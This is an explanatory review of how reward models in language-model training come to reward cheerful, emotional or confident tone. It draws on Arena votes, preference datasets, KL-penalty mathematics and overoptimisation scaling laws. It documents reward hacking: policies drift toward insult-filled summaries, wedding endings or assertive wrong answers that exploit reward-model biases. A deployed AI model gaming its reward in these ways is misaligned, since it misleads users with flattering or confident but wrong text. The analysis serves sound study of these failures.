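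The second result suggests that the lean does not come only from annotators who reward political views they share. It may come partly from the base language model, as the differences between "love" and "freedom" did, or from patterns in the datasets of true and false statements. If the statements on one side use warmer wording, the lean may also partly reflect tone rather than opinion.

Elle's 2025 paper, *Reward Model Perspectives*, compares the opinions that reward models favour with those of different social groups. It finds that the models match the opinions of several groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective did not solve the problem.

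Favouring one opinion over another is not the same as favouring opinionated text. Suppose a user asks about a disputed policy, and a reward model scores three answers of equal length and quality. Answer A supports the policy, answer B opposes it, and answer N sets out the arguments without taking a side. Two separate quantities matter:

lean = r(A) − r(B)
bonus for taking a side = (r(A) + r(B)) / 2 − r(N)

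If the scores are 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 3.0 for N, the lean is 1.0 in favour of the policy, but the bonus for taking a side is −1.5. This reward model has a political bias but penalises opinionated answers. If A and B both scored 3.0 and N scored 1.0, the lean would be zero and the bonus would be 2.0.

The pairs used by Fulay and colleagues measure only the lean, because both statements in each pair take a side. To measure the bonus, researchers would have to add a neutral answer to each pair and ask people to compare all three. The bonus may be negative for some questions, since reward models gave high scores to words such as "subjective" and "disputed" in the one-word tests. But a one-word answer can't set out both sides, so these scores are a poor guide to how reward models would score a full neutral answer.

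## Do people prefer emotional and opinionated answers, and how does training learn it?

On the website Chatbot Arena, two language models answer a visitor's question, and the visitor votes for the better answer. In many of these votes, one answer was neutral and the other emotional. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 blog post by the site's researchers, examines how the votes vary with the tone of the answers.

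### Cheerful answers win more votes

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model made by Google, labelled the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale. Its instructions defined "very positive" as extremely enthusiastic and cheerful, "neutral" as calm and factual, and "very negative" as angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. This table gives the percentage of votes that the tone in each row won against the tone in each column:

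| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative. In the current version of the post, Arena (formerly LMArena) takes this as a sign that people tend to prefer emotional answers, whether positive or negative, to dry, factual ones. If so, people would prefer emotional intensity as well as positive sentiment.

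The researchers give a simpler explanation for why very negative answers win. Some visitors write "Roast me" or "Make fun of me", which asks for a harsh answer. Their votes are weak evidence of how much people like harshness in other conversations.

The labels also combine several properties. "Negative" covers answers that are dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated. The post's example of a negative answer scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then says she has seven sisters when she has one. A voter who rejected that answer may have objected to the error more than the tone.

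These win rates don't adjust for length, or for which chatbot wrote the answer. If the strongest chatbots are also the most cheerful, cheerful answers will win even if nobody cares about tone. To adjust for this, the researchers extended a method that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang had introduced in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

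Here β_A and β_B are the overall strengths of the two chatbots, z is a list of differences in style between their answers, and γ is a list of weights. For length, z depends on the difference divided by the sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as almost equal while answers of 20 and 40 do not. The researchers fitted the weights twice, once with every style feature and once with only tone and emoji:

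| Feature | Weight, all features | Weight, tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold type | 0.014 | – |
| Number of emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

The size of a weight depends on how the researchers scaled the feature, so we can't read 0.029 as a gap in score, but we can compare the columns. Adding length and formatting cuts the bonus for very positive answers by 32% and the penalty for neutral ones by 44%. If the scaling is the same in both columns, length and formatting account for between a third and a half of the advantage of very positive answers over neutral ones. Very positive answers can be long, as in the post's example, where the user asks which actor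 had a Doberman called Kirk and the answer runs to several paragraphs of anecdotes, though it needs only a name.

The weight on emoji is close to zero, so emoji don't seem to win votes beyond what the cheerful tone around them does.

When the researchers controlled for tone, emoji, length and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Some of that movement comes from length and formatting. The researchers warn that their data are observational, and that positive answers may simply be better.

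### Seven datasets that disagree

Chatbot Arena's voters choose their own questions and come to the site for their own reasons, so their preferences may differ from those of people who label other preference data. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared seven datasets, including Arena's, without deciding in advance which properties to look for.

For each preference pair, they converted both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then applied a sparse autoencoder to this difference, rather than to the internals of a reward model. The autoencoder described the difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if the property it represents is stronger in answer A and negative if it is stronger in answer B.

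GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs in which it was highly active. A smaller version of GPT-5 then used only the description to judge which answer in each of 300 other pairs had more of the property. The researchers kept a feature only if these judgements correlated significantly with its values. They then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so the results complement Ye and colleagues' tests on factual questions.

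These are the features that concern opinion, neutrality, emotion, humour or criticism, with the change in win rate in percentage points:

| Property | Dataset | Description of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Opinion | PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Opinion | PRISM | Avoids moral and political judgements | +8 |
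| Opinion | PRISM | Shares personal experiences or opinions | +2 |
| Opinion | PRISM | Doesn't present both sides' arguments | 0 |
| Opinion | Arena | Mentions being an AI without opinions | −3 |
| Opinion | Helpful-harmless | Gives guidance instead of personal opinions | −3 |
| Opinion | Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences | +1 |
| Opinion | Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
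| Opinion | PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
| Neutrality | PRISM | Neutral, formal, non-partisan tone | +9 |
| Neutrality | PRISM | Neutral discussion of religion | +9 |
| Neutrality | PRISM | Neutral, impersonal tone without first-person opinions | +5 |
| Neutrality | PRISM | Neutral, informational tone without personal opinions | −8 |
| Neutrality | Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
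| Neutrality | Arena | Neutral reply that doesn't engage | −2 |
| Neutrality | Helpful-harmless | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| Neutrality | Community Alignment | Impersonal, analytical description | −9 |
| Neutrality | PKU-SafeRLHF | Formal, bureaucratic tone | +5 |
| Emotion | Helpful-harmless | Avoids emotions and moral judgements | −5 |
| Emotion | Helpful-harmless | Offers affirmation or good wishes | 0 |
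| Emotion | Helpful-harmless | Substantive advice instead of brief, enthusiastic affirmation | +6 |
| Emotion | PRISM | General emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 |
| Emotion | Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Emotion | Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |
| Emotion | PKU-SafeRLHF | Emotionally charged language about the user's situation | +2 |
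| Humour | Reddit | Joke instead of detailed guidance | +3 |
| Humour | Reddit | Curt, dismissive quip | −3 |
| Humour | Tulu 3 | Serious tone without humour | −12 |
| Criticism | Community Alignment | Optimistic, without social critique | +12 |
| Criticism | Community Alignment | Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | +36 |
| Criticism | Reddit | Cautionary and corrective advice | 0 |

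The small effects may be noise. In the Arena data, for example, only seven of the 22 features pass the paper's test of statistical significance.

The table gives little evidence that people generally prefer opinionated answers. PRISM is the most useful dataset for this question because its annotators discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. They rated answers lower for asserting definitive opinions, and lower still for refusing to give any opinion. Movva and colleagues conclude that these annotators want the model to engage with the subject while staying balanced. People do reward definitive answers in other datasets, but a definitive answer to a practical question on Reddit is mostly direct rather than opinionated.

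Two of the PRISM features have almost the same description, a neutral tone without personal opinions, but one raises the win rate by five points and the other lowers it by eight. The descriptions must be missing something, perhaps that the second feature is also active on evasive answers. Descriptions of a few words are too coarse to show whether people like neutrality.

The results for emotion are mixed too. Encouragement does well on Reddit, and PRISM's annotators like emotional support, even when it replaces practical advice. But in Community Alignment, a dataset where people choose among answers that express different values, answers focused on emotions and well-being do slightly worse than others.

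That last result could also occur if some people like such answers and others dislike them, because their choices would cancel out when pooled. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could check. The average weight on this feature was −0.02, and its standard deviation across annotators was 0.08, among the smallest they found. For comparison, the weight on prose instead of lists averaged −0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.42, and about 18% of annotators preferred prose. Most people in this dataset therefore seem close to indifferent about emotional subject matter, though they may still care about an emotional tone.

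Comparing descriptions across datasets is awkward because each dataset has its own features. The researchers therefore chose 12 properties and had a language model judge which answer showed more of each, on 10,000 pairs per dataset in five of the datasets. Several preferences changed direction:

- Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Arena and hurt it in the helpful-harmless data.
- Arena's voters strongly favour an informal, expressive tone, while a dislike of that tone is the largest effect in PRISM.
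- A critical stance that stresses harms helps on Reddit and hurts in Community Alignment.

This makes it easier to reconcile the 64% on Arena with the near-zero correlation between sentiment and choice that Oprea and Bâra found in the helpful-harmless data, since the two groups of people may differ. It also means that there is no single human benchmark for tone. A reward model could match Arena's voters exactly and still overvalue informality by the standards of PRISM's annotators. Developers who mix such datasets train on a compromise that may suit neither group.

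In the helpful-harmless data, answers that don't acknowledge the user's thanks have a win rate five points lower. This may explain why Riggs and Brinkmann's GPT-J reward model, trained on the same data, gives a bonus to "Thank you. No problem!" The model probably learned a sensible preference for replying to thanks, then applied it where the user hadn't thanked anyone.

### When people like the tone

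Suppose for a moment that the 64% on Arena measures only how much people like a very positive tone. In the Bradley-Terry model, the matching gap in score is

ln(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 0.58

A reward model trained on these votes should learn to score a very positive answer 0.58 higher than an equally good neutral one. This bonus matches the voters' preference, so the reward model is not overvaluing cheerfulness, even though the bonus looks large.

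But the 64% includes the effects of length, formatting and the strength of the chatbots, and probably of other kinds of quality that nobody measured. The same effects are mixed together in the votes used to train a reward model, and the model doesn't have to separate them. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if that feature doesn't cause people's choices.

### When tone only accompanies quality

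A reward model can learn a bonus for warmth from the choices of people who don't care about warmth. Suppose people choose between two answers by quality alone. Let q be the difference in quality and s the difference in warmth. Their choices then depend on the score gap w · q, where w is the true weight on quality.

Now suppose that the reward model can detect warmth but not quality. The best it can do is to predict a gap of b · s, with b chosen to make the average squared error small:

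average of (w · q − b · s)²

This error is smallest where its slope with respect to b is zero, which requires

average of s · (w · q − b · s) = 0

b = w × average(q · s) / average(s²)

Which answer comes first in a pair is arbitrary, so q and s both average zero. The two averages are then a covariance and a variance:

b = w × cov(q, s) / var(s)

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The model can't measure quality, so it gives the weight that quality should get to whatever measurable property correlates with it.

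If we measure q and s in standard deviations, cov(q, s) / var(s) is their correlation. If that correlation is 0.3 and the true weight is 1, then b is 0.3, and an answer that is one standard deviation warmer scores 0.3 higher. The reward model then predicts that people will choose the warmer answer 57% of the time, but if the two answers are equally good, people will choose it 50% of the time. For a difference of two standard deviations, the prediction is 65%, close to the figure for very positive answers on Arena. So a win rate of that size could arise even if no voter cared about tone.

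This is a linear approximation. Reward models learn from choices through a logistic loss, and the quality they don't capture adds noise to those choices, which shrinks the fitted weight. If q and s are normally distributed, the weight is about 0.25 instead of 0.3. A large network can also learn that warmth correlates with quality for some prompts and not for others, which a single number b can't represent.

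Real reward models do detect quality, only imperfectly. Suppose the model's estimate of quality is q plus random error, and let k be the share of the estimate's variance that comes from real quality. With ρ as the correlation between quality and warmth, the weight on warmth becomes

b = w × ρ(1 − k) / (1 − kρ²)

For ρ = 0.3 and w = 1, this gives:

| Share of real quality in the estimate (k) | Weight on warmth | Predicted win rate of an equally good answer, one standard deviation warmer |
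|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

The bonus shrinks as the reward model gets better at judging quality. We should therefore expect the largest unearned bonuses on questions where quality is hard to judge, such as specialised medical or legal ones, and smaller bonuses where the model can easily recognise a correct answer. If warm answers in a dataset are less accurate than plain ones, the same formula gives a penalty for warmth instead.

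The Arena regression shows this process on a small scale. The weight on very positive tone fell from 0.042 to 0.029 when the regression included length and formatting, so the difference came from those features. Some of the remaining 0.029 may come from qualities that nobody has measured.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied three benchmark tasks in which rewards learned from preferences failed to produce the desired behaviour. The factors it examined included irrelevant input features, noisy preferences, and information that the learner can't observe. For language models, most of the early work concerned length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes length as an easy shortcut for a reward model that can't observe the true causes of people's choices. It adds that such a model may do almost perfectly on held-out test data, because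 the shortcut works there too. High benchmark accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a reward model treats tone correctly.

A comparison from Bharadwaj and colleagues distinguishes a property people like from one that only accompanies what they like. In the Skywork training data, when only one answer used list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. They still preferred structure in pairs where rewriting changed little else, so the reward models' bonus for structure mostly reflected a real preference. People also chose answers with jargon slightly more often in the training data, but most disliked jargon in the rewritten pairs. The reward models' tolerance for jargon therefore came mostly from other properties that accompanied it.

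Movva and colleagues found that in Community Alignment, answers that stress environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as being in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that people rejected these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the request, as when someone asks for help building a website and the answer recommends a host that uses renewable energy. A reward model that learns to penalise sustainability itself will make mistakes when a user does ask about it, and it could learn to penalise criticism or strong feeling in the same way.

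*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that when the same users write the prompts and choose the answers, their aims affect both. For example, someone who enjoys jokes will write playful prompts and then vote for playful answers. If few people who dislike jokes write such prompts, the data can't show how they would have voted, and a reward model may score playful answers highly for them too.

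Only the borrowed bonus is plainly the reward model's own error. It improves the model's predictions on ordinary answers, because warmer answers are better on average. It fails when warmth changes and quality doesn't, as in a rewritten answer or the answers of a policy that has learned to add warmth. The reward model then scores the warmer answer higher, although people have no preference. If people like the warmth itself, the model's scores match their preferences on rewritten answers too.

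The bonus that warmth gets from its correlation with quality is harder to remove than to find. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes reward models as relying on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. If developers remove the weight on warmth but the model still can't judge quality well, the formula above suggests that part of that weight will move to another visible property, such as length or a confident tone.

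### Quick votes and considered judgement

A bonus that matches people's votes can still be too large if people would choose differently after more thought. Suppose voters who had time to check both answers would pick the very positive one only 55% of the time. The score gap should then be 0.20. A reward model that learned a gap of 0.58 from quick votes would overvalue the tone by 0.38, and no one could detect the error from its training data.

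The best evidence that quick judgements can be wrong in this way concerns confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had five language models write answers in different styles. One hidden instruction told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told them to be cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for errors, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. These are the percentages of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

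| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors, since they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 300 answers across five styles, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be partly chance. The 22-point gap between the two groups on assertive answers is much harder to explain by chance.

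People also rated assertive answers higher, with a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run in either direction, because people may read a good answer as a confident one. Assertiveness was also mixed with enthusiasm. When asked for a recipe in the assertive style, Llama 2 began "Ah, sloe gin! A classic, delicious, and versatile drink". Some of the apparent preference for confidence may therefore be a preference for cheerfulness, or the reverse.

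In the same study, one group gave only an overall score, and another checked each answer for a list of errors before scoring it. The second group's scores depended more on almost every type of error. So asking people to look for mistakes first, instead of judging quickly, changes what they reward. The second group's scores aren't necessarily the right ones, since a checklist can make people give too much weight to whatever is on it. But a reward model trained on the first group's scores will differ from one trained on the second group's.

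Annotation guidelines can determine how annotators rate opinions. The checklist in this study counted it as an error if a chatbot gave opinions or otherwise acted like a person. Few answers did so, and the researchers couldn't estimate how much this affected the overall scores. Annotators who follow such a rule would teach a reward model to penalise opinions, even if they personally liked opinionated answers.

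More recent work finds a similar bias toward confidence in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) starts from the premise that a capable reward model should rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct ones, then hedged wrong ones, and direct wrong ones last. The researchers put expressions of uncertainty in front of answers and compared the scores. Every model they tested scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. As with the confidence ratings that Leng and colleagues tested, this is clearly overvaluing, even without a poll of human preferences.

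Checking the facts may change voters' minds less about cheerfulness than about confidence. Confidence implies that an answer is likely to be right, so a voter who checks the facts can discover that it was false and change their mind. The answer about the Doberman ends with "Happy fact-hunting!", which contains no claim to check. A voter who liked that line at first glance might like it just as much after ten minutes of research, unless the research turned up a mistake that the cheerfulness had helped to hide.

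## How much can optimisation amplify a small bonus for tone?

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time on Arena, which corresponds to a score bonus of 0.58. If a reward model gave emotional answers this small bonus, optimisation could raise their share of a policy's answers from 10% to 26% or 97%, depending on the strength of the KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

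Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y, and π(y) the probability that the trained policy writes it. Training tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where the average is over the policy's answers, and KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the same answers. The KL term is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model seldom wrote. Its unit is the nat. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this objective to train models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, with β set to 0.05 in the main runs. One purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy close to the kind of text the reward model had learned from.

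The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all answers, so the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The policy can't affect the first term. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise.

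Now suppose that a share p of the starting model's answers are emotional, and that the reward model adds a bonus w to each of them. If the rest of the reward is distributed in the same way among emotional and plain answers, it cancels out, and the new share of emotional answers is

p · exp(w/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(w/β))

Training multiplies the odds of an emotional answer by exp(w/β), where w is the bonus. A bonus of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 3.2 if β is 0.5, and by about 330 if β is 0.1.

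This table compares two bonuses, both starting from a share of 10%. A bonus of 0.20 corresponds to people choosing the emotional answer 55% of the time.

| β | Share with a bonus of 0.20 | Share with a bonus of 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 86% | Over 99.9% |

If the considered preference is worth a bonus of 0.20 and the reward model has learned a bonus of 0.58, the error adds five percentage points to the share of emotional answers at a β of 1.0. With the same reward model, it adds 52 points at a β of 0.1.

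The 0.20 column also shows that optimisation can greatly amplify a bonus that people fully endorse. When people prefer the emotional answer 55% of the time, a policy trained with a β of 0.05 gives emotional answers 86% of the time. This happens because the objective rewards the policy for always choosing the more popular option, not for matching how often people choose each one. The policy would match those rates if β were 1.0 and the starting policy were evenly split. So a policy that is almost always cheerful doesn't prove that its reward model overvalues cheerfulness.

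The KL penalty gives little protection here because a change of tone adds little KL divergence. Moving from 10% emotional answers to 100% adds log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 nats if nothing else changes. At a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, while average reward rises by 0.9 × 0.58 ≈ 0.52.

### Where the formula breaks down

Emotional answers may also be better or worse than plain ones in other ways that affect their reward. If they score 0.3 lower on everything else, the net bonus is 0.28, and at a β of 0.1 their share rises to 65% instead of 97%. If they score 0.6 lower, their share falls slightly, to 8%.

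The spread of scores matters too. Suppose the rest of the reward follows a normal curve, with a standard deviation of s₁ among emotional answers and s₀ among plain ones. The difference then acts like an extra bonus of

(s₁² − s₀²) / (2β)

With standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4, this is 0.09 at a β of 0.5 and 0.45 at a β of 0.1. A weak penalty lets the policy concentrate on its few highest-scoring answers, and the group with more varied scores contains more of them. Emotional answers could therefore become more common without any bonus for emotion, because their scores vary more.

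The bonus may also differ between prompts. A good reward model might reward warmth in a reply to someone who is grieving and ignore it in a proof. If a reward model instead gives the same 0.58 bonus on every prompt, even a prompt that starts with 1% emotional answers ends up with 77% at a β of 0.1.

That assumes training reaches the optimum, which real training may not do. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, and the policy learns only from answers it writes. If it writes an emotional proof once in 10,000 attempts, it may never receive the bonus during training.

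Emotion also comes in degrees, which makes the problem worse. Suppose emotional intensity is normally distributed among the starting model's answers, and the reward model adds b for each standard deviation of intensity. At the optimum, average intensity is b/β standard deviations higher. In the earlier example of a reward model that could detect warmth but not quality, b was 0.3. Average warmth would therefore rise by 0.6 standard deviations at a β of 0.5, and by three at a β of 0.1. After a rise of three, the typical answer would be warmer than 99.9% of the original ones. The preference data would contain few answers that warm, so there is little reason to expect the bonus to stay constant that far out.

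### Choosing the best of many answers

In best-of-n selection, the developer leaves the policy unchanged, samples n answers to a prompt, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This puts the same kind of pressure on tone, because an answer that gets the bonus is more likely to be kept.

How much more likely depends on how widely the other scores vary. If all the answers are otherwise equal, any emotional answer in the sample wins. With a starting share of 10% and n = 10, the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the rest of the reward instead follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.58 has these approximate effects:

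| Answers sampled | KL from the starting model, in nats | Share of winners that are emotional |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 20% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 40% |

The KL figures come from the standard formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-n amplifies the bonus slowly, adding about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in samples. It would need roughly 10²² samples per prompt to reach the 97% that a KL penalty of 0.1 allows.

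Multiplying every score by ten would not change which answer best-of-n selects, but under a KL penalty it would have the same effect as dividing β by ten. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the reward, and the figures above apply only to scores on the Bradley-Terry scale.

### Curves of true quality

These formulas describe how a policy's tone changes, but not whether people like its answers less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality changes under the same pressure. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the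 gold model.

As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − c · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − c · log d)

The constants a and c differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (The paper calls them alpha and beta, but its beta is not the KL coefficient.) The first curve peaks at d = a/(2c), and the second at d = exp(a/c − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and c = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and the gain falls back to zero at 25 nats.

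Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. It still fit, which is better evidence than a fit to data they had already seen. Larger reward models had smaller values of c, so they could withstand more optimisation. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

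In their experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early, limiting how far the policy moved without improving the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds for tone, the penalty would reduce excess emotion by making the policy change less overall, without steering it toward better content.

The paper also helps to distinguish a bonus that slows improvement from one that lowers quality. If the error in a reward model's score is independent of true quality and both are normally distributed, the gold score should keep rising with the reward model's score, but more slowly than predicted. A bonus for warmth that people neither like nor dislike would have this effect. Quality falls only if optimisation produces text that people dislike or displaces something they value. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold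 score to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their example is length, which may correlate with quality in ordinary answers but not in very long ones. Warmth could also stop correlating with quality when it becomes extreme.

The paper's one printed set of winning answers contains no emotional text. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The winner was "A sponge" with ten samples and a description of a tornado with 100. The small reward model scored the tornado answer at 0.90, while the gold model scored it at −0.34. Over-optimisation can therefore produce a wrong answer in a neutral tone.

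The gold model is also a poor measure of excess tone, because it is itself a reward model. If it favours emotional text as the smaller models do, its score will rise as the policy becomes more emotional. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a limitation, and the differences between models built on Gemma and Llama suggest that reward models can inherit such biases from a shared base model.

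### What later work changes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. Smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so correcting for tone alone may not prevent it either.

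The most thorough recent revision concerns the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward. Leaving out constants, it is

gain ∝ √min(K, log M)

where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons. Below the limit set by the data, quality rises with the square root of KL, as Gao and colleagues had found. Beyond it, further optimisation brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the possible gain grows by only 41%.

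Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. But for the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than the finding that peak reward grows slowly. Results were similar for best-of-n selection and for reweighting sampled answers by exp(r/β). They left training a policy and using human labels to future work.

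Their theory suggests a KL limit of at most about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For 300,000 comparisons, that is 12.6 nats. Moving from 10% to 100% emotional answers requires 2.3 nats, so the policy's tone could change completely even if a developer followed this advice.

Collecting new labels as the policy changes should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds c · d · log k to the final gold score. The second round adds 0.69 · c · d and the third only 0.41 · c · d. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, retraining also slowed over-optimisation but helped less each round. For tone, the benefit would depend on which answers people compare, because choices between two effusive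 answers give little evidence of whether people want effusiveness.

Newer reward models often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. According to the survey, better reasoning doesn't necessarily make such a model more robust when a policy trains against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also treats a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test and the trained policy's performance as separate questions.

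### Summaries full of insults

Stiennon and colleagues provide the best-documented case of optimisation producing emotional text. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model with a range of KL penalties, then asked people to compare the summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavier optimisation people liked them less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

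An appendix prints summaries from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting point. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics says he "stubbornly" puts it off and ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls". Of eight of the printed summaries, six describe someone as acting "stubbornly", and the other two use "insistently" and "obsessively". Most end with a plea for help, often spelled "halp". The researchers call the summaries low quality, but note that they still convey the rough gist of the posts.

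This text is opinionated, intense and strongly negative, the opposite of the cheerfulness that wins votes on Arena. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't always lead toward positive sentiment.

The dataset may explain the pleas for help. About two thirds of its posts concern relationships, and many ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with the writer's question. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their later reward models favoured such a question where it didn't belong, by adding "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories. The 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the version with the question 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 26% of the time. The smaller model had apparently learned to reward a request for advice even when the post didn't contain one. The early reward model may have had the same fault, and "pls halp" may be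 an exaggerated request for advice.

This evidence comes from the people who ran the experiment, and human ratings show that the result was bad. But the ratings cover the whole summaries, which contain misspellings, repeated question marks and stock phrases as well as insults. Nobody removed the insults and scored the summaries again, so we don't know whether the insults raised the reward model's score or were just part of a template that scored well for other reasons.

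The main policies were trained with a β of 0.05, at which even a bonus of 0.20 for emotional wording should raise its share from 10% to 86%. But the summaries printed from these policies are mostly plain, and people preferred them to the human-written ones. Either the later reward models had no such bonus, or training stopped well short of the optimum.

### Stories that end in weddings

The evidence for the wedding-party case is far more anecdotal. The best available source is *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post that relays an account from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. In this account, OpenAI researchers accidentally over-optimised a GPT policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the policy's story ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot led there reasonably, but at least once the policy inserted a section break and started an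 unrelated story about a wedding.

The post introduces the story with "It was something like this" and gives no sample text, model size or KL divergence. The prompts all came from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. The post also has a prominent correction, because its writer wrongly assumed that another OpenAI model was trained with RLHF. This error doesn't make the wedding story false, but it shows how easily second-hand claims about training methods can be wrong.

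Even if the story is accurate, it doesn't show a reward model overvaluing emotion relative to people's preferences, because the reward was for positive sentiment from the start, as it was for the film-review policies that Marks and colleagues studied. The case adds an example of a policy satisfying a reward for tone by changing the subject. The sentiment model probably classified weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events, so ending any story with a wedding earned the most reward. A study that counted only exclamation marks or emotional adjectives could miss this change of subject.

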